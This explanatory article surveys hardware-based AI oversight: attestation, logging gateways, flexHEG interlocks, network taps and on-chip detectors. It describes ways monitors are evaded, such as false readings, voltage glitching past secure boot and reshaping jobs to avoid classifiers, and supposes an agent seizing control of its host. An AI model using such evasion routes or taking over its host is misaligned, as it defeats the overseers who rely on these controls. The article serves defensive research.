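# Hardware-level enforcement for AI: verifying, logging and intercepting the data that passes between model servers and users

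## What is being proposed, and why put it in hardware?

Hardware-level enforcement for AI is a family of proposals to move some of an AI service's safety functions from ordinary software into chips and network equipment. Companies that serve chatbots today mostly rely on software. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run a guard, a classifier or small model that screens prompts and replies for harmful content. Both safeguards let some harmful exchanges through, and whoever controls the computer can remove the guard. The proposals would add a device that this person cannot easily reach, such as a second processor beside the AI chip or a box on the cable that leads out of the building. Depending on the design, the device would check what the machines are running, record the traffic, or block messages.

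Most published designs verify how somebody uses computing power: how many chips they use, where, for how long and to run which model. Typically, these designs try to prove that a data centre ran the jobs its owner declared. Few judge the content of messages, for example by recognising a bomb recipe.

### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question from a laptop. The laptop encrypts the question with TLS, the protocol that secures web pages, and sends it over the internet in packets. Each packet has a header, which holds the addresses and sequence numbers that network equipment needs, and a payload, which holds a piece of the encrypted question.

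*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the next stages for a large AI data centre. The packets first reach a router at the physical border of the site. They are still encrypted there, so equipment at that point can read little beyond the headers. Behind the router, a front-end gateway ends the TLS connection and decrypts the traffic. The question then travels as plain text through the internal network to one particular server. Some operators (the companies or states that run the data centre and serve the model) also encrypt their internal links, and a device on those cables would again receive ciphertext.

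At the server, a network card takes the packets off the cable and passes the data to the host computer, which has an ordinary processor and its own memory and operating system. Serving software on the host may pass the prompt to a guard. The software cuts the text into tokens, which are numbered words or fragments of words, groups the request with other users' requests, and sends the numbers to an accelerator, a chip such as a GPU or TPU that does the arithmetic of running or training a model. The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so many work on a single answer together, exchanging intermediate results over their own fast network. Engineers call this traffic inside the site "east-west", and traffic between the site and the outside world "north-south".

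The accelerator produces the reply one token at a time, and the host turns the tokens back into text. A guard can screen the text at this point, before it reaches the user. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (2025) describes one such method, Self-Defense, which prompts the same model or a second one to decide whether the finished reply is malicious. The reply then returns the way the question came, through the network card, the internal network, the gateway (which encrypts it) and the border router to the laptop. Chat services usually stream their replies, and Cankaya and colleagues allow for about 200 bytes of packaging around each token. Streaming complicates screening because the user starts reading before the reply is finished, so a guard that needs the whole reply has to hold everything back until the end.

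### Verification, logging and interception

Verification means giving an outside party, the verifier, evidence for a claim about what the machines did. A sealed electricity meter does this for a power supplier, which gets a reading it can trust without entering the home. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) gives an early example for AI, in which a cloud customer wants to know that the service is running the advertised model rather than a weaker, cheaper one. Checking this doesn't require anyone to read a conversation.

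Logging means keeping a record that no one can later change without detection. If parents complain that a chatbot gave their child instructions for making explosives, an investigator can use a reliable log to find the exchange and confirm that the service sent that reply, but logging doesn't stop the reply from reaching the child.

In interception, the device drops, delays or alters a message in transit. Only interception can prevent the harm from a single reply, but it needs the most capable hardware because a program must immediately decide what counts as harmful. Mistakes are also more serious. A false alarm in a log wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, whereas one at an interception point cuts off a legitimate user, such as a chemistry teacher planning a lesson.

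One device can combine these functions. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway device that rewrites packet headers and evens out packet timing, a kind of interception that prevents anyone from hiding messages there. The device also logs fingerprints of the payloads, which a separate facility can later use to verify the operator's account of its work. It does not block replies for their content.

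### Hashes, signatures, TEEs and attestation

Four standard tools of computer security recur in nearly all of these designs.

A hash function turns any amount of data, from one word to a day's traffic, into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. An operator can therefore hand over the hash of a conversation, known as a hash commitment, and keep the conversation itself. If an auditor later asks for the text, the operator provides it and the auditor hashes it again. If the text has been altered, the new hash won't match the original.

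A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner of the private key uses it to compute a number from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the number was computed from that message with that private key. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests signing the hashes of log entries with a key that exists only on the trusted logging device, so that an intruder who took over the server could not forge an entry. The signature shows only that the entry came from the device and has not been altered since. If somebody feeds the device false data, the device will still sign it.

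A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose code and data the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or change. The computer's owner is meant to be shut out too. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Intel's SGX isolates a single process, Intel's TDX isolates a whole virtual machine, and NVIDIA's H100 has its TEE on the accelerator itself. Ansari also lists attacks that broke SGX's isolation, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt.

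Remote attestation lets a distant party check exactly which code is running, using a statement signed by the hardware. The hardware hashes the code as it loads. The distant party sends a fresh random number, so that an earlier answer cannot be reused. The hardware signs the hash and the random number together, and the distant party checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the expected program. On the H100, the chain of trust begins with keys that NVIDIA fuses into the chip at manufacture. A successful attestation can establish that a particular guard program started, but not that the program is good at spotting dangerous replies.

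### Why a software guard may not be enough

A software guard is usually a program on machines that the operator administers. The serving software calls it, waits for a verdict and acts on it. Someone with administrator rights can delete the call, raise the threshold until nothing triggers the guard, or open a second route to the model that skips it. The same can happen by accident, when an engineer turns the guard off for a load test and forgets to turn it back on, or when a new release sends one type of request straight to the model. Either way, the service looks the same from outside.

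A separate chip changes this if all the traffic must pass through it and the host cannot reprogram it. A network card with its own processor and firmware may keep filtering after an intruder has taken over the host's operating system, because the intruder's commands run on a different processor. To meet the first condition, Cankaya and colleagues have to assume that someone physically monitors the building, so that no traffic leaves by another cable. The second condition requires the card to check the origin of new firmware, since a card that accepts any firmware from the host protects little better than the software it replaced.

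*What if we enforced AI model safety at the level of GPUs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rightly notes that only the party that controls the server can screen prompts and replies, so no one screens an open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download) when a criminal runs it on private machines. The post proposes that a GPU should refuse to load any model without a safety certificate. It places the check in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for its GPUs, but CUDA runs on the host, where the person the check is meant to restrict can tamper with it. The post also concedes that nobody has a reliable way to determine that a model is safe, and falls back on certifying that the model is unchanged from its developer's release.

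A classifier used as a guard makes the same mistakes on a special chip as on a server. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) found that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. An operator can retrain a software guard when a new attack appears, but a flaw in a chip's circuits stays until somebody replaces the chip.

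### Four adversaries

How much the hardware adds depends on the opponent, and the literature has at least four in mind.

A malicious user is outside the data centre and can only send messages. The usual attack is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it should refuse. Interception addresses this attack directly, and logging helps the operator find and close the account. Verification helps only indirectly, by assuring outsiders that the guard was on. Moving the guard into hardware gains little here, because this user could not switch off a software guard either.

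The case for separate hardware is strongest against an intruder on the host, who has either broken into the server or works for the operator and abuses that access. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* considers an intruder who steals the model's parameters by hiding them in the traffic to users. The defence depends on a complete log, and the intruder can defeat it by sending replies that never enter the log, by logging the reply the model would have given instead of the data that actually left, or by altering the records later. A logging device outside the host, on the only route out, makes all three harder. An interception device in the same place could slow or stop the theft, and attestation could reveal that someone had replaced the serving software.

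Most of the verification literature is concerned with a dishonest operator that owns the building, buys the hardware and employs the people who maintain it. The operator may run work that it never declared. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions operators that reshape a job so that a monitoring system does not classify it as AI, or that spread it over several data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that an operator may claim more computing than took place, for example by reporting the same job several times, which can hide capacity for something else. Logs help only if the operator cannot edit them or leave things out, and interception helps only if the operator cannot control the device, even though it sits on the operator's own premises. Ansari doubts that anyone can build hardware that a state could never open,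 and considers it more realistic to aim for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, as in international inspections of nuclear material.

The last adversary is the model itself. A model that only writes replies can do harm only through them, so interception and logging apply to it much as they do to a malicious user. An agent, meaning a model that runs programs and carries out long tasks on its own, might also gain control of its host, and would then resemble the intruder. Verification helps least when the model is the adversary, because proof that the declared model is running does not show that the model is safe. Attestation could still confirm that the restraints around it are in place.

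### How the idea reached policy and industry

In September 2024, the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", open-source mechanisms that manufacturers would add to accelerators. They were meant to let countries verify and automate compliance with agreements about AI without exposing each other's secrets.

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, brought the subject to a wider audience in January 2025. A short passage on monitoring and intervention with specialised hardware covers ways to verify how much computing a developer uses, when and where, what types of model and process are running, and whether a developer trained a particular model. The experts judged the work to be at an early stage. Chips such as the H100 already had some of the necessary parts, but nobody had proved hardware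 monitoring at scale. A well-resourced attacker might compromise it and leak sensitive information, and a careless implementation could threaten users' interests. The same chapter discusses filters for harmful content separately.

That division has held since. Researchers and officials from many countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their published consensus described hardware mechanisms as a way for providers of computing power to learn who is running what on their machines, where and how much. It added that such mechanisms might halt a job that fails an authentication check, and named engineering as the main barrier. The text that followed a second meeting in May 2026 put more emphasis on informing outsiders. The hardware would produce attestations for regulators, auditors or treaty partners, and the provider would learn nothing about a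 customer's work unless the customer chose to share it. This text opened with the condition "given trusted hardware", which much of the research is still trying to meet. Both documents treated filters on a chatbot's replies as a separate item.

In September 2025 Richard Ho, head of hardware at OpenAI, argued for safety functions in the machines themselves in *Agents, Architecture, and Alignment*, a keynote at the AI Infra Summit in Santa Clara. According to The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*, he said that safety "has to be built into the hardware" because present safety software assumes that the hardware is secure and that someone can always pull the plug. Ho called the models "really devious" and expected agents to keep working in the background for long periods while no user is typing.

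Ho listed four measures: real-time kill switches in the system that coordinates a cluster of accelerators, sensors in the silicon that detect abnormal patterns of computation and memory use, secure enclaves (another name for TEEs) in processors and accelerators, and trusted execution paths that enforce alignment policies at the chip level. The kill switches would stop whole jobs, and the sensors would register how a chip behaves without reading any text. Only the trusted execution paths might extend to the content of a reply, and they are the vaguest of the four. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reported much the same measures, and neither account includes a design for any of them. OpenAI now has its own silicon in which to try them, having announced Jalapeño, a chip for running language models that came out of Ho's hardware programme.

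### What the published designs check

Ansari's survey sorts the proposals into 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. The monitoring group includes billing records, power consumption, counters for arithmetic operations and ways to locate a chip from signal delays. Enforcement ranges from export controls to off-switches that disable a chip when its licence expires. None of the 20 screens the text of a prompt or a reply, and an off-switch of this kind would stop a chip regardless of what text it was producing.

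Even some of the work that deals with messages is meant to protect the model's weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* examines messages because an intruder might use them to send out stolen weights. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities, mentions "AI firewalls" that strictly validate inputs and outputs, but lists them among measures to control access to a model's weights.

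The imbalance is understandable. Computing power, as Ansari puts it, is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. It needs large buildings and a great deal of electricity, governments can restrict chip sales, and operations can be counted. Whether an explanation of a laboratory method is harmful is harder to settle, because it depends on who asks and why, and two honest reviewers may disagree. A filter meant to stop a reply also has to finish before the user reads it, but verification doesn't have to be immediate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* separates capturing evidence from evaluating it, so that the checking can happen afterwards, on random samples, in a room with no network connection.

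A few proposals try to join the two aims. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* covers the familiar uses, thresholds on training and checks on a chip's location, and a more ambitious one, in which hardware attests that a model has specific safety features. If one of those features were a guard, software would still judge the messages, and its makers could keep improving it, while the hardware would show outsiders that nobody had removed the guard.

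## Where could the hardware sit, and what could it see there?

A guard has to read the question, and usually some of the conversation before it, to judge whether an answer is dangerous. But an accelerator receives this text as a sequence of token numbers. It replaces each token with a list of several thousand other numbers and multiplies those by the model's parameters, layer after layer. It does much the same multiplications for a bread recipe as for a bomb recipe, with different values.

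A device further out, on the cables between the servers and the users, can read text only if the operator's equipment decrypts the traffic first. It is also easier to avoid, because an engineer who queries the model from a machine inside the building sends nothing past the outer gateway. The central difficulty in choosing a position is that hardware close to the arithmetic is hard to bypass but handles only numbers, without the meaning they carry.

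### On the accelerator

An accelerator already contains small general-purpose processors beside its arithmetic units. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites reports that NVIDIA puts between 10 and 40 of them on each GPU. Some of these make up a management processor that communicates with the driver software on the host and can access everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. With new firmware, such a processor might record the kernels (the small programs a GPU runs), count operations, or stop the chip when a licence expires. To feed it false data, an attacker would have to interfere with signals that never leave the chip.

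The processor could read the model's weights and the tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold intermediate results. It could also find the token numbers, but to turn them back into a conversation, the firmware would need the model's tokeniser (which lists the text each number stands for), the tokens' location in memory, and a record of which user's request occupies which row of the batch. All of this comes from serving software on the host, which an intruder may control. Each chip also performs only a share of a large model's calculations, and Petrie and Aarne point out that an accelerator viewed alone may seem to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

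Firmware updates can in principle reach chips already in use, but only with the manufacturer's help, because a chip with secure boot accepts only firmware the manufacturer has signed. On chips without special protection, an attacker with physical access can bypass secure boot by disturbing the supply voltage during the signature check, so that the chip accepts unsigned firmware. Outsiders would also struggle to confirm what the firmware on a proprietary chip does.

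A dedicated monitoring circuit on the same die would be harder to defeat. The chip and its monitor would be made in the same process, so nobody could divert chips from the factory before the monitor was added. But the circuit can't be added to a finished chip, and new designs take years to displace old ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly concludes that built-in features could give the most complete view of how a chip is used, but that they require trust in the supplier, and that owners may have to replace insecure chips.

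Jalapeño, the chip from Richard Ho's programme at OpenAI, is an obvious place to look for such features. OpenAI has published a good deal about the chip but has not mentioned a safety function. OpenAI's June announcement (2026) covers efficiency, manufacturing partners and the nine months from initial design to tape-out, when a design goes to the factory. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), from August, adds benchmark results and a plan to begin deployment by the end of the year. Ho and two colleagues then presented the chip at the Hot Chips conference. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) goes through their talk slide by slide, covering memory, networking and programming, and mentions no kill switch, secure enclave, attestation or sensor for abnormal computation.

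Timing may partly explain this. OpenAI had the architecture concept in late 2024 and sent the design to the factory in late 2025, so Ho's keynote that September probably came too late to change much. The stated aims for the next two generations are again efficiency and speed. OpenAI may have security features that it doesn't advertise, and a kill switch in the software that coordinates a cluster would need no new circuit. But nothing on the public record shows that Jalapeño, a fast inference chip, enforces safety in hardware.

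### In the memory

Accelerators keep their data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* describes a base die at the bottom of each stack, with several layers of memory above it and very fine connections to the processor. All data the processor reads from the stack or writes to it passes through this die.

*Guaranteeable Memory*, Petrie's poster for a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes putting an open-source "guarantee chiplet" beneath the memory. The chiplet would observe memory traffic directly and attest to what it found. It could take snapshots of the memory, record the instructions sent to the GPU, or test the operator's account of a job by checking random parts of it.

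Random checking works because recomputing one entry of a matrix product takes few operations. Suppose the operator claims that the chip multiplied matrix A by matrix B. The chiplet reads one row of A and one column of B, multiplies them, and compares the result with the corresponding entry in memory. If a share *f* of the entries is false, the chance that *k* independent checks find at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If 1% of the entries are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding one.

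Petrie claims three advantages for this position. The chiplet would not have to trust the main processor. One design could fit accelerators from several makers, because HBM follows a common standard. And an attacker could hardly reach the chiplet without damaging the assembly, since it would lie underneath the memory stack.

Samsung and SK Hynix, the two large memory makers, have both built memory chips with useful processing power, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Petrie and Aarne's April 2025 survey had described this as something manufacturers were still attempting. Samsung's version places a small arithmetic unit beside each pair of memory banks, which lets the chip use about 4.9 terabytes of data a second internally, four times what it can send out. SK Hynix built its version on graphics memory, not HBM. Both are designed to speed up the model's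 arithmetic, and neither monitors anything. The survey identifies limited computing power as the main weakness of such memory, and this would also limit a monitor built into it.

HBM4, the newest generation, may offer a better opportunity to add monitoring hardware. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, describe a move to custom base dies and name OpenAI, NVIDIA and AMD among the companies working on custom memory. A company that orders its own base die could ask for a monitoring circuit in it, although the uses they list, such as moving the memory controller off the main chip, are meant to improve performance.

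Even then the chiplet could only sample the data, because Jalapeño's memory delivers up to 15.4 terabytes a second, or about 55,000 terabytes an hour, from a single chip. The numbers would be as hard to interpret as those on the processor, for the same reasons. Retrofitting is impossible because the manufacturer seals the memory into the package.

Petrie and Aarne suggest monitoring existing machines by reading their memory from outside. NVIDIA allows other companies' devices to read GPU memory directly over PCIe, the standard connection for cards in a server. A monitor could occupy a spare slot or replace the server's control module, a plug-in board that manages the machine and already measures its power use. Neither device would be on the main data path, so a sophisticated attacker might feed it false readings. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which keeps a customer's data private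 from the machine's owner, also blocked all such reads as of 2025.

### On the data path: flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is the most detailed public design for a monitor next to an accelerator. Its two main parts are a guarantee processor, which checks whether the accelerator is used according to agreed rules, and a tamper-resistant enclosure around both the processor and the accelerator. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, place the guarantee processor between the AI chip and the rest of the world so it can examine everything that enters or leaves the chip.

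**The guarantee processor** would be small and open-source, so that parties who distrust each other could all inspect it. It needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers, and keys to sign its findings. Petrie and Aarne want it to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing blocks on an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU, about half a percent of the GPU's capacity. The confidential data stays on the device. The processor produces a signed certificate, for example that a training run used fewer than a certain number of operations, and the owner decides whether to show it to anyone. The processor can also enforce a rule by refusing to let the accelerator run. Its software changes only if enough of the agreed parties sign the update.

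**The interlock** is meant to stop the operator from feeding the guarantee processor false data. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement of the idea, included an "accelerator interlock" that instructions would have to pass through. In the 2025 design, the interlock is the only way for data or instructions to get into the accelerator. The guarantee processor can then work with little information about the accelerator's internals, which would help when a new type of chip comes out.

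The closer the hardware sits to the centre of the machine, the faster it must handle data. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring GPUs over NVIDIA's NVLink connections, and 128 over PCIe. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of this traffic would take computing power equal to about 11% of the chip's own for memory, 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for PCIe. They therefore also consider a simpler interlock that leaves encryption to other hardware and only reads a buffer as data passes through.

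**A repurposed network card** is the version they favour for existing machines. Current cards handle up to 800 gigabits a second and often have programmable processors and encryption circuits. An operator can replace the card without replacing the accelerator, and Amazon already fits its own cards in its NVIDIA racks. Amazon's Nitro cards are also a precedent for the security role because they keep different customers' virtual machines apart. However, the big cloud companies would have to adapt their own network protocols and custom hardware, at some expense.

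A network card also covers less than the ideal interlock. In NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, 72 GPUs exchange data through NVLink switches, and each GPU gets its instructions from a processor on the same board. None of this traffic crosses the network card, so the black box becomes a whole server or rack, and the enclosure has to surround all of it. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling this gap by having the card read the accelerators' memory, but they list possible falsification of the readings as an unsolved problem.

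**Encrypted cluster formation** controls which accelerators can work together. The procedure has seven steps:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which, giving each device's unique ID.
2. Each guarantee processor works out from the declaration where it has to send data.
3. It gets the public keys of those devices, either from a table it holds or from an outside governance system, which may refuse the request or attach limits on time and bandwidth.
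4. It makes a random session key and loads it into the encryption circuit on its outgoing path.
5. It encrypts the session key with the public key of each approved recipient and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that the sender has approval.
7. They load the session key into the decryption circuit on their incoming path, and the work can begin.

A device outside the declared group receives only ciphertext, so an operator cannot secretly join two clusters into a larger one. If a governance system handles the third step, it also sees the size and layout of each cluster before the job starts. To save work, each sender uses the same session key for all its recipients. Anyone who broke into one device could therefore read or forge messages from every sender whose key that device held.

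**Checking the workload** is the least finished part of the design. With logging, the device takes snapshots of memory at random moments and stores their hashes. An auditor can later ask for the snapshots, along with the code and data that explain the changes between them. The audit reveals a great deal to the auditor and takes skilled engineers a long time. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest keeping the log on site like an aircraft's black box, for use only after an incident, or releasing it after a delay, once its secrets have lost some of their value.

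Automatic scanning reveals less. The device measures power use, clock cycles, memory use and the pattern of messages between accelerators, and a classifier uses these to estimate the type of job, such as reinforcement learning. The classifier will sometimes flag a legitimate job, and the developer may not want to disclose the job's details to clear it. A developer can also keep altering a forbidden job until it is no longer flagged, though this is riskier for one who wants to avoid discovery, because an updated classifier can be run on the old logs. Petrie and Aarne also suggest running a language model locally to search the logs for signs that a job has been disguised. It would examine kernels and usage statistics rather than users' conversations.

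The option they most want to develop requires the developer's software to declare each operation as it happens. The guarantee processor recomputes a random sample of the results and records how each piece of data was produced. They estimate that this record grows by roughly 10 kilobytes a second for each accelerator, or a gigabyte a second for a cluster of 100,000, which is too much for every device to hold a full copy.

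Some rules can be enforced using only a summary. To count the operations that went into a model, each interlock attaches its current tally to the data it sends, with a separate entry for each accelerator that contributed. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the devices kept only one total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries show that 2,000 of B's 3,000 came from A, so the total correctly stays at 3,000. For a million accelerators, the tally would take up only about 30 megabytes.

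The device can count operations without having to interpret the numbers, and it could enforce most of the rules flexHEG is intended for in the same way. FlexHEG would contribute to safer replies indirectly. Petrie and colleagues describe "controlled deployment", in which a developer encrypts a model so that only approved flexHEG devices can decrypt it, and only with the intended safeguards in place. Those safeguards could include a software guard. The hardware is still much less developed than the design, and the prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention works from measurements of power use.

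### On the network card: BlueField and DOCA

NVIDIA already sells an independent processor for the edge of the server, the BlueField data processing unit (DPU), which is a network card with its own processors. NVIDIA builds the BlueField-4 into every compute tray of its Vera Rubin NVL72 racks. The card's NVIDIA software, DOCA, runs separately from the host.

DOCA Argus looks for intruders by copying parts of the host's memory directly, without installing anything on the host. It identifies the host's version of Linux and uses a map of that version to find where the operating system keeps its lists of running programs. It then uses hashes of the program files to compare the running programs with a list of expected ones, and checks which files they open and which connections they make. The comparison is fairly reliable on AI servers because they run many copies of the same packaged software,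 which should all behave alike. Argus can raise an alert over an unknown program, an unexpected library or a reverse shell (a connection that lets an intruder type commands from outside).

DOCA Vault controls access to files. The card presents network storage to the host as if it were a local drive, so every request for a file goes through the card. Vault allows or refuses each attempt to open, read or write a file based on the request and Argus's data about the program making it. NVIDIA says Vault can block the theft of models and data, among other things.

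DOCA Flow is mainly used as a Layer 4 firewall, which filters network traffic by address, port and connection, so it also works on encrypted traffic. Reading the messages themselves requires a Layer 7 firewall. NVIDIA offers Flow as a toolkit that security companies can use to build Layer 7 firewalls and "AI security gateways" on the card.

The card may well have the physical access to find a prompt in the host's memory, but NVIDIA describes no function of Argus that reads or assesses prompts, and presents it as a tool that exports operational data without personal information. If an attacker steals an administrator's password, opens a reverse shell on a model server and begins to copy the weights, Argus has several things to detect and Vault may block the copying. When a user types a jailbreak and receives instructions for making a nerve agent, however, Argus has nothing to report, because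 the server runs its usual programs, opens its usual files and replies over its usual connection.

An AI security gateway built with Flow could do this second job if it received plain text and had a good enough classifier. NVIDIA's figure of up to 800 gigabits a second doesn't show how fast the gateway would do this, because the figure is for enforcing network and file policies, and a classifier has to do far more work on each message.

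BlueField could still help a software guard. If the operator includes the guard in the list of programs that should be running, Argus ought to detect when somebody replaces it. BlueField protects an honest operator from intruders, but the operator sets the policies on the card, so the card alone gives an outside verifier little protection from a dishonest operator.

### On the cables

A network tap is the easiest of these devices to add because it attaches to a cable and requires no change to the server. A tap on the back-end network, which connects accelerators in different servers, receives tensors. A tap on the front-end network, which connects the servers to storage and the internet, receives prompts and replies.

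MIRI chooses the front end for its verification system. Back-end traffic is much heavier and tolerates less delay, so taps there would be expensive and could slow the work down. The tensors captured there would also mean little without a record of the tokens the servers were processing at the time, and the front-end cable already carries those tokens.

Prompts and replies share a cable with engineers' remote logins, files from storage, scheduling messages and other customers' traffic. MIRI's tap receives all of this as one stream of bytes and cannot identify where a prompt begins. It is designed to read only the addressing and transport information, never the contents, because a device with so little logic gives an attacker very little to exploit. Other machines reassemble the messages later. This works for logging, but a tap meant to stop a harmful reply would have to reassemble and evaluate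 the reply immediately, and would lose much of that simplicity.

The operator and the verifier also have to agree how many machines should share a tap. Putting one on each server would require many devices, while using one for a whole cluster is cheaper but misses all traffic between the machines inside it. The clusters are large. Jalapeño's fastest network links 128 chips, and a wider one links 2,048. OpenAI designed Jalapeño so that an entire workload can stay within one connected system, so a tap at the edge of that system might capture only the question and the answer. That would be enough for a guard but far too little to check the computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also considers taps on the traffic between chips, and notes that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware close to the chip.

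Monitoring the data centre's outer link takes the fewest devices. A tap there can read messages only on the inner side of the gateway, so the logging gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose belongs at this boundary. But much of the data never crosses it, such as when an agent searches a database and writes its findings to a file in the same building, or when an employee uses the model from inside. A device at the outer link also cannot identify from the text alone which model wrote a reply.

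Better privacy protection could leave only ciphertext visible at the gateway, the taps and the network card. A user's device might encrypt a question so that only a trusted execution environment on the server can decrypt it, and the H100 GPU can already encrypt its PCIe traffic. A guard could then work only inside the trusted execution environment, next to the model, and outsiders would have to rely on attestation to know that it was there.

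### The positions compared

| Position | What it can read | What is missing | How to get round it | Retrofit to existing machines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator die and firmware | Kernels, weights, tensors, token numbers | Tokeniser, link between tokens and users, work on other chips | Break secure boot, or compromise the maker | Firmware only, with the maker's signature |
| Chiplet under the memory | Data and instructions going to and from memory | Same as on the die, plus results that never leave the processor | Attack the sealed package | No |
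| Card in a spare slot, or server control module | Accelerator memory, power use | Same as on the die; confidential computing may block access | Supply false readings | Yes |
| Interlock beside the chip | All data and instructions entering or leaving | Meaning of the tensors, activity inside the chip | Open the enclosure | No; a network-card version is possible |
| Back-end network card | Tensors sent between servers | NVLink traffic, readable text | Keep the work within one rack | Yes, with the operator's cooperation |
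| Front-end network card or DPU | Host memory; prompts and replies if unencrypted | Accelerators' internal work | Use another network connection, or change the card's policies | Yes; standard in Vera Rubin racks |
| Tap on a server or rack | Front-end traffic, as text if unencrypted | Boundaries between messages, work behind the tap | Add another cable or a wireless link | Yes |
| Data centre's outer link | Ciphertext before the gateway, text just behind it | Internal traffic, which model replied | Use the model from inside the building | Yes, with the fewest devices |

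## Can a chip recognise an attack or a harmful reply?

Wherever the hardware sits, a program on it has to identify harmful messages before it can stop them. Engineers first built this kind of detection into image-recognition accelerators, a few years before chatbots came into wide use. They wanted to detect adversarial images, which are pictures altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a neural network misclassify them. For example, a sticker on a stop sign can lead a network to label it a yield sign.

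### Accelerators that detect altered images

*Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) compares an image's path through a neural network with the usual path for its predicted class. The system traces the path backwards from the output neuron for that class. In each layer it keeps the smallest set of neurons that together supply a fixed share, typically half, of the value passed on. It records this activation path as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit per neuron. Before deployment, the designers merge the paths of correctly classified training images into a class path, which changes little after about 100 images. Class paths differ a good deal; on AlexNet, an eight-layer network, the paths of two classes were on average only 36% alike. The system flags a picture labelled "yield sign" if its path has little in common with the yield-sign path.

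Gan and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector scores a random altered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The most thorough version of Ptolemy reached 0.94 on AlexNet, but each image took 12.3 times as long to process, and 195 times as long on ResNet18, a deeper network with 18 layers. The fastest version picks out neurons above a fixed threshold in one layer while the accelerator computes the next. On AlexNet it lost some accuracy and added 2.1% to the running time, but it made ResNet18 take 2.1 times as long. The 2% overhead in the paper's abstract therefore applies only to AlexNet. The extra circuits enlarged the test accelerator by 5.2%.

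*HASI* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021), a design from Ohio State University, relies on the idea that an altered image sits in a small region of wrong answers, so a slight disturbance pushes it out. The design runs each image through the network once as normal and again after randomly dropping some of the network's weights, dropping more when the first answer is more confident. It then compares the two lists of class probabilities. If the difference is very small, it treats the image as clean, and if the difference is very large, it treats the image as an attack. Anything in between leads to another run with weights dropped.

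HASI detected 86% of altered images on one network and 88% on another, and wrongly flagged 6% of clean ones. Processing an image took 1.58 to 2 times as long as on an unprotected accelerator, compared with 14 to 20 times for the same method in software on a GPU. Against attacks designed to evade HASI, the detection rate fell as low as 81% on the first network and 39% on the second, although the images in those cases were also the most heavily altered.

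*DetectX* (Moitra and Panda, 2021) looks for signs of the attack in a chip's electrical currents. It works on analog crossbar chips, a different technology from GPUs and TPUs. These chips store each weight as the conductance of a tiny memory device and apply the input as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through each device is the product of its conductance and voltage, and the currents in each column add up on a shared wire. DetectX totals the column currents in the network's first layer. Altered images produce slightly higher totals than clean ones, but the gap is too small to use, so Moitra and Panda retrained the network to widen it. A small table on the chip then converts each total into a probability that the image is clean.

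The AUC was above 0.95 for 13 of the 18 combinations of dataset and attack in the main results, but fell as low as 0.65 for a weak attack on the most varied set of pictures. DetectX used 10 to 25 times less energy than earlier detectors that ran a second neural network. But the retraining reduced the network's accuracy on clean pictures from 87% to 80% on the easiest dataset and from 54% to 42% on the hardest. All these results come from simulations, and the main tests assumed memory devices without manufacturing variation.

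### Why the results do not carry over to language models

An adversarial image causes a network to make an error, and all three detectors look for signs of that error in the network's internal values or outputs. A harmful exchange with a chatbot may contain no such error. If somebody asks in plain words how to make a nerve agent and the model answers correctly, the model has processed the request normally, and the harm comes from what the answer lets the person do.

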